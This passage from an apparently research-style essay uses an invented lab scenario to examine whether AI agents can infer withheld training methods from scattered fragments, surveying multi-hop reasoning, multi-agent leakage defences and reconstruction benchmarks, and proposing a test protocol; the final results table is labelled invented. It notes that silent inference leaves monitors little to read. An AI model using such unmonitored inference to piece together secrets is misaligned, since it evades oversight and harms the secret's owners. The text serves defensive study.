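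Keeping histories also has problems. The LOCK Data Views system recorded which files had gone into answers for LOW users and raised the labels when the combination became too revealing. Ashby and colleagues warn that such auditing may be too cumbersome, catches only limited kinds of inference and depends on how long the records last. A patient user could outlast the records by collecting slowly. Someone must also decide how much information a user may combine. In their example of a technology company, each employee's degree is public, but the whole collection would reveal which critical technologies the company works on. They ask whether the limit should be ten employees, a tenth of the staff or everyone on one project, and have no general answer.

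A history that covers only one user can't prevent collusion, because two people can each collect half the fragments and combine them. Thuraisingham discusses a proposal to give users samples of data too small to support reliable conclusions, and the objection that several groups could pool their samples. She replies that the owner could keep track of everything it gives out. She also notes that releasing no samples at all, as was suggested at a 1998 conference, would withhold data that are perfectly safe.

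### What carries over to agents

Farkas and Jajodia's survey of the field, *The Inference Problem*, appeared in 2002 in the same journal as Thuraisingham's article. Thuraisingham warned in that article that data-mining tools let unsophisticated users make deductions that had once required considerable skill. Generalist agents reduce the skill required much further, but they also remove one of the difficulties auditors used to face.

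Everything an agent reads during a session passes through software, so FrontierOrg can keep a complete exposure history, a record of everything an agent, or a set of agents that share information, has been shown. A database could log a clerk's queries but not what the clerk overheard or remembered. *Inferring Secret Information in Relational Databases* addresses how to identify which authorised user could have been the source of a leak. With these histories, FrontierOrg could narrow the list of sessions that might be the source and rerun the most likely ones without particular fragments.

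Full histories also make collusion easier to control, because agents usually exchange information through channels that the company can record. But if FrontierOrg ran 30,000 agents at once, as Anthropic reported doing in August, and treated them all as one reader, their combined history would soon include almost every fragment in the company, and the auditor would have to refuse nearly everything. FrontierOrg would need to keep groups of agents apart for the histories to be useful. Labels that follow information from one agent to another could help it check that the groups stay apart.

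The rest of the theory carries over less well. A database query has a precise meaning, so software can calculate which records it covers and which answers are possible. Dr. Chen's agent asks questions in ordinary language and receives paragraphs. No auditor can list all the paragraphs that ALPINE might write, or reliably predict what an agent would conclude from each. A practical compromise is to restrict ALPINE's replies to forms with a few fixed fields, for which the old methods work reasonably well, though the replies will be less helpful.

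The closed-world assumption fails for an agent because the agent has background knowledge. The exposure history shows what the agent read at FrontierOrg but not what its model learned in training, which may include thousands of approximate dependencies between batch sizes, learning rates and schedules. An auditor could use a copy of the agent's model to estimate what the agent would infer. That is probably better than a hand-written list of rules, though the estimate would be out of date as soon as SUMMIT adopted a stronger model.

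A different problem is that an agent can run experiments. A clerk who asked the payroll database about Patel's salary had no other way to learn it, so a refusal kept it secret and a consistent lie could go undetected for years. SUMMIT's agent can train a small model and measure the effect that ALPINE's owner refused to discuss. If the owner had instead said that text difficulty made no difference, and the agent's runs showed a large saving, the agent would have found a useful method and a reason to suspect that ALPINE was hiding it.

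## Evidence that language models combine scattered facts

An exposure history can show that SUMMIT's agent has read the summary and the storage request, but not whether the agent will connect them. Researchers have tested two relevant abilities. The first is combining facts in the model's context, which is the text available to it while it works, including its instructions, the documents it has opened and its own notes. The second is combining facts that appeared in separate training documents and are stored only in the model's weights. If FrontierOrg trained its model on internal documents, the model could combine ALPINE's fragments before any session began.

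### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can work out something that its training documents imply but never state. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a narrow set of examples. In one task, each example gave the distance or direction between one of five places, with names such as "City 50337", and a real city at least 2,000 kilometres away.

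After the model had seen about 5,000 examples for each place, the researchers asked it which city each place was. The prompt contained none of the distances, and the model had to answer without reasoning in writing. It named the right city 56 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked about local food and offered dishes from neighbouring countries as alternatives, the model gave the right dish an average probability of 57 per cent.

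The other tasks used the same approach with more abstract secrets. These results are for GPT-3.5:

| Task | What the training examples contained | What the model had to work out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances from an unnamed city to known ones | The city | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single tosses of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Low accuracy, but better than chance |
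| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a function with a random name | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions, such as x + 14; poor for more complicated ones |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from one of two functions, with no names | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden zeros and ones is odd | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the right value |

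The usual baseline was the model's tendency to give the same answer when asked about a different item, which allows for lucky guesses.

The coins show most clearly that a model can pool weak evidence. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time with 90 per cent confidence. The fine-tuned models' probabilities distinguished the two coins in 22 of 24 cases. FrontierOrg would face the same problem if it fine-tuned a model on thousands of individually harmless ALPINE job records and the model could then name the method behind them. No session in SUMMIT would need to open a record, so the exposure history would be empty.

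Treutlein and colleagues doubt that the models they tested could combine scattered facts in cases that matter for safety. Performance varied widely and depended on the wording of the question, especially for more complex secrets. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, which suggests that the ability improves with scale, although the two models may also differ in design and training.

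Both are several generations old, and later work has found related abilities in other models. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after training on facts about invented chatbots, could use those facts to infer which chatbot had produced examples in its later training data. It could do this for only some kinds of behaviour, and the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to behave more generally as if it were living in that century.

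### Chains of learned facts

Models do much worse when they have to follow a chain from one learned fact to another. Researchers call each link in the chain a hop. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the single facts, and they could also answer well when asked where Russ's spouse was born if they reasoned in writing. Without written reasoning they did no better than chance, even though their training had included 450 similar chains with the answers.

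The researchers suspect that training on the first fact teaches a model to produce the name "Hay", but not to use it to look up something else. Once the model has written the name, it can read the name like any other word.

Training from scratch gives similar results. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97 per cent of questions about single facts but only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions, such as when somebody's friend was born. The researchers then added statements combining such facts about some of the people to the training data. Accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 76 per cent, but stayed at 1 or 2 per cent for everyone else.

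Models need far more training examples to learn longer chains. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on questions with two, three and four hops. It could eventually answer all of them without written reasoning, but three-hop questions required 5 to 10 times as many training examples as two-hop questions, and four-hop questions required 20 to 100 times as many. Most of the increase came from the number of possible combinations of relations. When the researchers fixed the first two relations in every four-hop question, the model needed no more examples than it had for two-hop questions.

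A laboratory is unlikely to have thousands of worked examples of someone deducing another team's recipe from its paperwork, so this kind of training probably won't happen by accident.

A different model design might reduce the need for training examples. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that a small model failed two-step questions whenever the second fact had never appeared as the second step of a training question. The model's upper layers had learned to turn an answer into a word, but not to look up another fact. Running the same layers twice largely removed the problem.

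That remedy may not last under ordinary training, though. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built models that also pass through their layers twice. Two of their three variants answered the hard questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answers. When they were trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, their accuracy on those questions rose and then declined.

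These failures seem to conflict with City 50337, where GPT-3.5 connected a number to a city and then to the local food. One likely reason for the difference is that knowing the hidden location helped the model predict thousands of training examples, so training rewarded the model for finding it. Training did not reward Balesni's models for connecting Russ to Showing while they learned the two separate facts. GPT-3.5 also already knew about Paris and its food, so only the link from the number to Paris was new.

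Another of Balesni and colleagues' experiments supports this second explanation. They trained Llama 3 8B on new facts about invented people, for example that one person's favourite programming language was Scala, and then asked questions such as who created that person's favourite language. The model answered about 20 per cent of these questions correctly without written reasoning. It could recall only about 65 per cent of the real-world facts, so it probably combined the two facts in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. The fact about the invented person resembles an internal detail of ALPINE's work, and the fact about Scala's creator resembles something in the published literature. A model trained on FrontierOrg's documents could therefore sometimes combine an internal detail with a published fact without written reasoning, even if it could not combine two internal details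 that way.

### Facts in the same prompt

Models combine facts much more reliably when the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models with publicly downloadable weights, with written reasoning switched off. A typical two-hop question asked what year the director of *Jaws* was born. In one version, the prompt stated the necessary facts under invented names, so that models could not rely on memory, and mixed them with 16 decoy chains. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94 per cent of the three-hop questions.

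When the models had to rely on memory, they correctly answered only 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions, although the researchers had checked that the models could recall each fact separately.

The label K7 links ALPINE's settings spreadsheet to the public schedule in a two-hop chain. FrontierOrg should assume that an agent with both records in its context can follow that chain.

Accuracy falls quickly as chains lengthen. At six hops, it was between 4 and 29 per cent with invented names, and between 36 and 71 per cent with real names, which let the models also draw on what they remembered. Familiarity with a subject evidently makes up for some weakness in reasoning, which should worry a laboratory whose secret combines published methods. Neither this study nor Balesni's tests the exact mixture that SUMMIT's agent would face, with some links only in the prompt and the others only in memory.

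Questions about film directors also tell the model which links to follow. Detkov and colleagues set a harder task, in which the prompt listed the connections among 50 to 60 points and the model had to name a point exactly two steps from a given start. The model had to choose a route itself and rule out any shorter one. The models named a direct neighbour correctly at least 99 per cent of the time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. An agent searching FrontierOrg's tickets must also choose which links to follow, and most of the tickets will not help it.

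Irrelevant text can reduce accuracy on even the simplest chains of facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words), that had to answer a two-hop question about birth years from seven short sentences. The best model was right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and it lost most of that advantage when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

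*CRiT-QA* (2026) uses more plausible distractions, with false chains that branch off from the true one. GPT-4o's score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 52.8 on two-hop questions to 36.5 on four-hop questions. Questions with more hops also had more false chains, so it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the extra hops. Both results come from models much weaker than the best current agents.

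More importantly, an agent can usually reason in writing. *Omanic* (2026) found that models answering directly got only about 60 per cent of multi-hop questions right, even when they knew every separate fact. Written reasoning reduced the errors at each step, though later steps still failed more often than earlier ones. A model that can write down its intermediate results no longer depends on the silent lookups that Balesni's models failed at.

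The best recent figures are much higher. *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, without special preparation, answered 86.9 per cent of three-hop questions, 85.2 per cent of four-hop and 82.2 per cent of five-hop. A much smaller model, trained on about 20,000 verified facts from the field, did better at every length and answered 88 per cent of the five-hop questions. A laboratory therefore can't judge the danger from an agent by its size alone, since a small model with the right training may outperform a larger one in a specialist field.

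Any test on real facts can overstate a model's ability to combine them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might correctly answer "the United States" only because it has often seen her name and that country together, so the researchers exclude questions where this could have happened. A correct answer does the same damage to a secret's owner whether the model reached it by a shortcut or by reasoning. But if ALPINE's combination is new, no published text connects its parts, so tests that exclude shortcuts are a better guide to whether a model could infer it.

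### Harmless answers from several agents

These experiments put all the facts in one prompt or in one model's weights, but in a company the facts may be spread across several agents. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, built 119 scenarios in which a questioner had to collect information from several agents, each with its own table. For example, one agent's table links a customer number to John, another's lists that customer's purchases of a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and a third's shows that John's insurance claims include no heart condition. Together, these facts suggest that John is checking himself for an undiagnosed heart problem.

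Each scenario had a harmful version, in which several answers together revealed something sensitive, and a harmless version that also required several answers. The questioner was Qwen3-32B in every case. Patil and colleagues tried six defences with three models as the defending agents. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of harmful inferences that failed, and the second is the percentage of harmless ones that succeeded.

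| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step before answering | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also consult a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
| Also consult the questions asked so far | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimate what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
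| Take several votes from one agent; any vote can block | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Pool the agents' histories and let any agent block | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, Qwen and Gemini treated harmful and harmless questions alike. For Qwen, 68.9 per cent of the harmless inferences succeeded, and the same share of the harmful ones at least partly succeeded. Nearly a third of the harmless attempts failed, which suggests that many of the harmful attempts counted as blocked also failed because the questioner made a mistake. The defences are probably somewhat less effective than the first figures suggest.

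Estimating the questioner's aims stopped most harmful inferences, but it lowered success on harmless questions by 13 percentage points for Gemini and almost 12 for Qwen, compared with the simplest defence. Pooling the histories avoided that loss and still blocked between 86 and 90 per cent of harmful attempts. Even so, the best result was only 61.8 per cent on the strictest measure, which requires the harmless question to succeed and the harmful one to leak nothing.

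A record of earlier questions helped only a model that could interpret it. When Patil and colleagues gave the defending agents this record, GPT-5's blocking rate rose from 75.9 to 92.1 per cent, but Qwen's fell by six points. FrontierOrg's exposure histories would give equally uneven protection if a weak agent checked them.

The stronger defences would also create two problems for FrontierOrg. They rely on a list of sensitive combinations, and a list that described ALPINE's recipe would itself be a clue. The pooled history also contains the agents' earlier answers, so anyone who could read it would have all the collected fragments without asking any questions.

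The researchers give the questioner a correct plan for what to ask, which is a large advantage. They describe the results as an approximate upper limit on leakage with perfect planning. But that limit applies to Qwen3-32B, and a more capable questioner might recover more from partial answers or rephrase a question after a refusal. The limit also applies to tables with exact entries, not to prose like ALPINE's replies.

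The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) distinguishes between deductions that need only one response and those that need two or more. It finds that controls on individual steps are least effective against the second kind. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) formally analyzes the same problem for chains of agents.

### Clues in an agent's own messages

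An agent's own web searches can also supply the fragments. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) concerns research agents that read a company's private documents and search the web in the same task. An adversary sees only the searches and tries to infer the private facts by combining them. If SUMMIT's agent looked up methods for measuring text difficulty, then storage formats for prediction errors, then the cost of logging them, a search provider could guess much the same thing about ALPINE as the agent did.

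During training, the researchers penalize the agent whenever a model playing the adversary can infer more from the agent's searches. This lets the agent learn which individual searches make the whole set more revealing, but the training can only guard against inferences that the adversary model can make.

*InferPriv* (2026) applies a similar idea to personal attributes. It tests whether a recipient could infer sensitive facts about a user from cues in an assistant's ordinary messages, even though the assistant never states those facts. Earlier privacy tests mostly looked for direct disclosure. In these scenarios, the assistant is doing an everyday task and nobody is attacking it. The mechanism resembles the one in Holtzman and West's stories.

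Personal attributes are usually easier to guess than research methods. A reader guessing somebody's country or medical condition can choose from a familiar list, and a single phrase may be enough to identify the right one. An email from ALPINE's agent might similarly reveal that its team is pleased with a result or short of storage, but it would rarely contain enough to identify a training schedule.

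### From short chains to a training recipe

SUMMIT's agent could probably connect run K7 to its settings, and could plausibly suspect that ALPINE weights examples by prediction error. Both inferences need only a few links, some of which are in the literature. Rebuilding the recipe would take many more links. Gemini's accuracy in neuroscience fell by about 3 per cent with each extra hop from three to five. If that rate continued, the model would still get slightly more than half of twenty-hop chains right, but nobody has shown that it would.

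Inferring a recipe also differs from these tests in more than the number of steps. In nearly all the tests, the answer is a name, a number or a date, and the designers know that the available facts determine it. The summary and the storage request might be consistent with dozens of recipes. Some of the agent's fragments might be irrelevant or out of date, and the agent would have to decide for itself when it had enough evidence. It might also fail to consider a truly new idea.

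The tests also leave out some of an agent's advantages. Many forbid written reasoning, and none lets the model run an experiment to check a doubtful link.

Most of these figures also don't show whether an agent is more dangerous than a person with the same documents, because Treutlein, Detkov, Patil and their colleagues compare models with baselines or other models, not with people.

If an agent doesn't mention a secret, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't inferred it. Balesni and colleagues warn that models may fail artificial tests because of the set-up rather than a real limit on what they can do. FrontierOrg's monitors can read an agent's reasoning if it has to write it out to connect several fragments, but they would have much less to read if it made a two-hop connection silently. The first visible sign might then be a dataset plan that suited ALPINE's recipe unusually well. To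 find out whether agents can work out a usable method from such fragments, researchers have to test them on technical methods whose details the researchers already know.

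## Measuring how well models reconstruct withheld methods

A test on a known method needs a definition of what counts as working it out. SUMMIT's agent might name ALPINE's idea, which is to weight training examples by prediction error. It might specify the method by also giving the schedule, the learning rate and every other choice an engineer would need to copy it. Or it might build a version that performs as well as the original, which here means a training run that saves as much computing power as ALPINE's. Only building a version is full reconstruction, and FrontierOrg would lose its lead as a result, but correctly naming the idea could still save a competitor months of searching.

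An agent can do well at one of these and badly at another. The literature contains many ways of weighting examples by error, so an agent that has named the idea may still choose the wrong weighting. An agent with a complete specification may write buggy code that loses the saving. An agent can also match the saving without guessing ALPINE's idea, by finding a different method that works equally well. DeepSeek's R1 scored about as well as o1, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did so by the same method.

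### Known improvements with graded hints

Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, measured building. They took their methods from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model, GPT-2, to a fixed standard in the shortest time on one machine with eight chips. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes in June 2024 to less than 3 minutes by May 2025. Each of the benchmark's 19 tasks gives an agent the training script behind one record and asks it to match the next. The score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

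share recovered = (old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record)

If the old record is 10 minutes and the new one is 8, an agent that reaches 9 minutes has recovered half the speed-up.

Some agents also received hints that described the change behind the new record in pseudocode, ordinary prose or a short research paper. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20 per cent on average. The table shows the average shares that two models recovered with hints, using the search program that did best overall.

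| Hints | o3-mini (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 43% | 16% |
| Prose description | 17% | 7% |
| Short paper | 25% | 20% |
| All three | 46% | 41% |

These hints were much stronger than fragments, because each one openly described the method. Even so, o3-mini recovered less than half of the speed-up, so an agent of that generation could have stolen another team's pseudocode and still failed to get most of the benefit.

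R1's scores also suggest that a document that repeats what an agent has already read may still help if the agent didn't fully understand the first version. All three hints described the same change, so a perfect reader would have gained little from the second and third, but R1 recovered twice as much with all three as with the best single hint.

More text did not always help, though. One record depended on a programming tool that was probably too new for the models to know, so the researchers added its documentation to the prompt. R1's score on that record fell from 9 to 7 per cent and o3-mini's from 10 to 6.

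Zhao and colleagues also had o3-mini build each improvement on its own earlier code instead of the human record-holder's. It recovered about 60 per cent of the first speed-up, about 20 per cent of the second and nothing by the third. An agent reconstructing a recipe like ALPINE's, which has several interdependent parts, could accumulate errors in the same way.

These models are now well out of date. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, list a 2026 experiment in which the company Prime Intellect had agents search automatically through NanoGPT training configurations. Prime Intellect reported that the agents beat its human baseline. The agents were free to find any faster configuration and did not have to recover a particular contestant's improvement, so the result is evidence of better engineering but provides little evidence about inference.

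### Building from a complete description

*PaperBench* (2025) gives an agent a published machine-learning paper, so the agent does not have to guess the method, and asks it to reproduce the results with code written from scratch. Each paper's authors helped write and check a detailed marking scheme, and a language model does the marking. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes a cheaper version, which marks the code without running it. The best average score on the full test in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) was 33.73 out of 100. Marking all 20 papers once cost about $832, which limits how often researchers can repeat the test.

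The latest results come from *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026), which extends the approach to other sciences. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, earned 59 per cent of the available marks across 93 tasks but passed the 90 per cent threshold for a full reproduction on only 13. It did better at modelling (73 per cent) and running the experiments (69 per cent) than at validating the results (53 per cent). The average across models ranged from 34 per cent on radio-frequency filters to 84 per cent on computational materials science. The tasks differ from PaperBench's, so the rise from 34 per cent on that benchmark to 59 per cent on this one doesn't measure progress.

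A secret's owner would find the marks harder to interpret than the count of full reproductions. An agent with 59 per cent of the marks for ALPINE's recipe might reproduce most of the saving, or it might have missed the one setting that produces it. FrontierOrg would learn more by running the agent's version and measuring the saving.

Any of these figures may soon be too low. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) found large gains on the tests that researchers had repeated with later models. On MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning competitions, the best score rose from 17 per cent in October 2024 to 64 per cent in February 2026. Researchers have run many other tests only once, and those scores are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

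### Naming an idea from what surrounds it

In the tests described so far, the agent either reads the method or improves a script. Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction*, withheld the method. They gave seven models only the titles and abstracts of the earlier works that a paper cites, and asked each model for five guesses at the paper's idea. A bibliography is a good public substitute for a set of fragments, but it gives the models more help than most fragments would, because the people who compiled it knew the answer. An agent in SUMMIT, by contrast, would have to pick the relevant tickets out of thousands.

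Across 643 papers in six fields, the models' average rates of correct guesses ranged from 3.4 to 15 per cent. Machine learning was the hardest field, where the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 8.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then had four models review one another's guesses, revise them and choose five in a tournament. The rate for machine learning rose to 22.9 per cent, though some of the gain may come simply from selecting five guesses out of 20.

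The best single models matched the true idea with 14.6 per cent of their guesses, but at least one of their five guesses was right for 55.1 per cent of the papers. The first figure matters more to a thief who can afford only one large training run, and the second to one who can test five ideas cheaply. The tournament raised the second figure only slightly, to 57.1 per cent. It mostly produced more correct guesses for papers that a single model could already solve.

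Other benchmarks hide different parts of a paper. *AAAR-1.0* (2024) deletes the experiments, along with any sentence elsewhere that would reveal them, and asks the model to infer what the authors tested. *NatureBench* (2026) lists several more, including AutoExperiment, which hides parts of a paper's code, and FIRE-Bench, which asks agents to rediscover a known finding from a general question.

He-Yueya, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GIANTS*, came closer to testing whether a model can combine findings. They gave a model summaries of two earlier papers and asked for the main insight of a third paper that had built on both. A model judge compared the answer with the real insight on a scale of 1 to 10. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, averaged 4.75, which roughly means that its answers were on the right topic but missed the central contribution. The much larger Gemini 3 Pro did about the same.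 After being trained for this task, the small model scored 34 per cent higher than Gemini, even on pairs of papers it hadn't seen. In a side comparison, another small model did better with both earlier papers than with one, which is the kind of evidence that a study of mosaics needs. But the model wasn't also tested without either paper, so the comparison doesn't show what it could have guessed unaided.

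### The price of an idea in bits

*Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) measures how much help a model needs to work out the idea in a hidden paper, in bits, the unit Shannon used. The model asks multiple-choice questions about the paper and states in advance how likely it thinks each answer is. A second model, which has read a summary of the paper, can reply only by choosing one of the answers. If the first model gave the chosen answer probability p, that answer counts as log₂(1/p) bits of help, so an answer it considered 30 per cent likely counts as 1.74 bits. The bits are then summed over all the questions.

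Wen and colleagues tested five models on 87 popular papers from May to September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 needed the least help, a median of 69.9 bits, for a judge to accept that it had recovered both the central object of the research and the mechanism that defines it. Getting the general direction right took about 47 bits at best. They also proved that a model that needs K bits of help on average has a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ of producing the idea with no help. For 70 bits, this minimum is less than one in 10²¹, but the true probability may be far higher.

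ALPINE's invented recipe needed only 15 bits because the reader already had a list of 32,768 candidates. Wen and colleagues' models had to get to such a list first. For one paper, about a shared library of skills for AI agents, the first 11.9 bits established only the field, and the model had arrived at a library of reusable skills by 32.8 bits. SUMMIT's agent would start with much of this information, since everyone at FrontierOrg knows that ALPINE works on cheaper training. The later bits are harder to obtain. When Opus 5 needed a concept that was missing from its own suggestions, it could request the first two letters of the word. These requests made up a fifth of its keyword searches and almost half of the bits those searches used.

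None of the five models reconstructed the methods in one paper, the technical report on Kimi K3, even according to the more lenient of two judges. Kimi K3 is a large model that, according to Wen and colleagues, combines many new techniques. A laboratory's full training recipe probably resembles that report more than a paper with one main idea.

FrontierOrg could adapt this method to its own fragments by measuring the price of ALPINE's idea twice, first for an agent that had read nothing from ALPINE and then for one that had read the summary. The fall in price would estimate how much the summary revealed. FrontierOrg would have to repeat each measurement many times, because two sets of runs with Opus 5 had nearly the same median price but often differed on individual papers.

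### Choosing between guesses

An agent with several plausible guesses can save money by predicting which one will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance, even when they could look up related papers. By May 2026, smaller models trained for this kind of comparison were matching or beating frontier models, according to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026).

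Lessons from earlier experiments also help models. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records of real experiments, which used over 171,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Lessons from the same setting raised the correlation between the models' rankings of untried changes and the true ranking by 0.27. When an agent could run only a fixed number of experiments, these lessons increased the best improvement it found by 15.8 per cent, and lessons from other settings increased it by 11.6 per cent. Supplying lessons could help more than switching models.

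FrontierOrg's old experiment logs may contain nothing about ALPINE, so no reviewer would treat them as fragments of ALPINE's secret. But SUMMIT's agent could still learn from them which kinds of change usually work on the company's models, and so need to test fewer candidates.

### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues came closest to testing agents on secret methods. They found two research teams with papers under review that were not yet public, and gave an agent each team's central question without hinting at the answer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use for each question, separate funds for experiments and full access to the web.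 The two teams then graded the agent's papers as if reviewing them for a major conference.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and several faults in its rented machines. Its early hypotheses were also good, and both sets of authors noted that these resembled their own first approaches. But it tested them on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them when the results were weak, and never returned to them. In the second project it gave up on every approach within 14 hours and then argued that no such detector could exist. It left more than half of its model budget unspent in each project.

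A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, but this agent spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and the markers had their own answers in mind and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and have released the reviews.

In the terms used for ALPINE, these agents came close to naming some of the right ideas but built nothing useful from them. They had no fragments, so their results are a baseline for what an agent can do unaided. I suspect even one fragment would have changed the second project. Like o1's published scores, a chat message mentioning a working detector would have given the agent a reason to return to its better ideas.

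None of these studies gave an agent scattered documents about a method that its owner was keeping secret. Laboratories can run that test on themselves, but they would have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders also can't always test the strongest agents. Kirgis and colleagues could not use Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A laboratory doesn't have to impose such limits on the agents it uses internally.

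### What can distort a score

A model may have read about the method during training. The NanoGPT records were public, and Zhao and colleagues could not rule out that some models had seen them. Chen and colleagues compared papers published before and after 22 March 2026, the latest training cutoff they estimated for any of their models. Single models' match rates were on average 2.7 percentage points higher on the older papers, but in machine learning the gap was often absent or reversed. The two groups contained different mixes of papers, so memory may not explain the difference. Wen and colleagues used only recent papers and removed any that a model could recall from the title. Even for a recent paper, talks, code or earlier drafts may have reached the training data, and a laboratory's own model may have trained on internal documents.

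Markers may also accept answers that are too vague. In Wen and colleagues' skill library example, the accepted answer did not mention that the real system builds skills from code repositories. Accepting it is reasonable in a test of the central idea, but a competitor would need that detail. Wen and colleagues noticed vague wording in other answers too. Chen and colleagues found that Claude and GPT models were more lenient judges than Kimi and GLM models, but had not yet checked any of them against people. The answers from their tournament were also about twice as long as those from single models, which gave a judge more text to match. He-Yueya and colleagues did check their judge against two doctoral students and found a correlation of 0.76 between their scores, but on only 60 answers.

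Independent discovery can also be mistaken for inference. If SUMMIT's agent names prediction-error weighting after reading ten ALPINE documents, but would have suggested it without them, FrontierOrg might restrict access to all ten unnecessarily.

A model's failure to reconstruct a method can also mislead. The models that scored at chance in the 2025 prediction study had not been trained for the task, and specially trained models later did much better. An evaluator who wants to show that a secret is safe should therefore put as much effort into helping the agent as a determined thief would.

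### A protocol for testing fragments

A laboratory could deal with most of these problems by extending the rerun test, which compares an agent that has seen the fragments with one that hasn't:

1. **Choose the methods.** Take several that teams finished after the model's training cutoff and never published, and confirm that no internal document about them entered its training data.
2. **Write the answers first.** For each method, record the idea in one sentence, list the design choices, and fix the performance that a rebuilt version must reach.
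3. **Collect realistic fragments.** Use summaries, tickets and logs that an agent outside the compartment could actually open, and remove any that state the method.
4. **Vary what the agent sees.** Start with no fragments, then try each one alone, then growing sets. Ask the same question every time, in a fresh session. Include some sessions with unrelated documents of similar length, in case any extra text improves the answers.
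5. **Allow experiments in half the sessions.** Give every session with experiments the same computing budget.
6. **Mark blind.** Hide from the markers which fragments the agent saw. Show them the true method among several plausible false ones, and count an answer only if they can tell which one it describes. Run any code the agent wrote and measure its performance.
7. **Report the gain over no fragments.** Do this separately for naming, specifying and building, and count every failed session.

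The false methods in the sixth step keep vague answers from earning credit. An answer such as "the recipe adapts the order of the data" would fit half a dozen methods, so the markers could not pick out the right one.

Even ten fragments have 1,024 possible subsets, so the examiners would have to add fragments one at a time in several random orders, and they might miss a dangerous combination.

The first step is also harder than it looks, because a newer model has a later cutoff and so fewer methods qualify. The examiners may be tempted to test an older model instead, which would underestimate the danger. They also need to see both the secret and the fragments, which the need-to-know rule exists to prevent. FrontierOrg could use recently superseded methods, since leaking those would do less harm, but the results would then apply to ALPINE only if its recipe and paperwork were similar to theirs.

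### An invented result

Suppose FrontierOrg runs the protocol on 40 such methods. Each has two fragments, a sanitised summary and a request for storage. In each condition, the agent gets five sessions per method, with one attempt per session to name the idea. All the numbers here are invented.

| What the agent sees | Sessions | Correct | Success | Gain over no fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fragments | 200 | 20 | 10% | |
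| Summary only | 200 | 30 | 15% | 5 points |
| Storage request only | 200 | 30 | 15% | 5 points |
| Both | 200 | 120 | 60% | 50 points |

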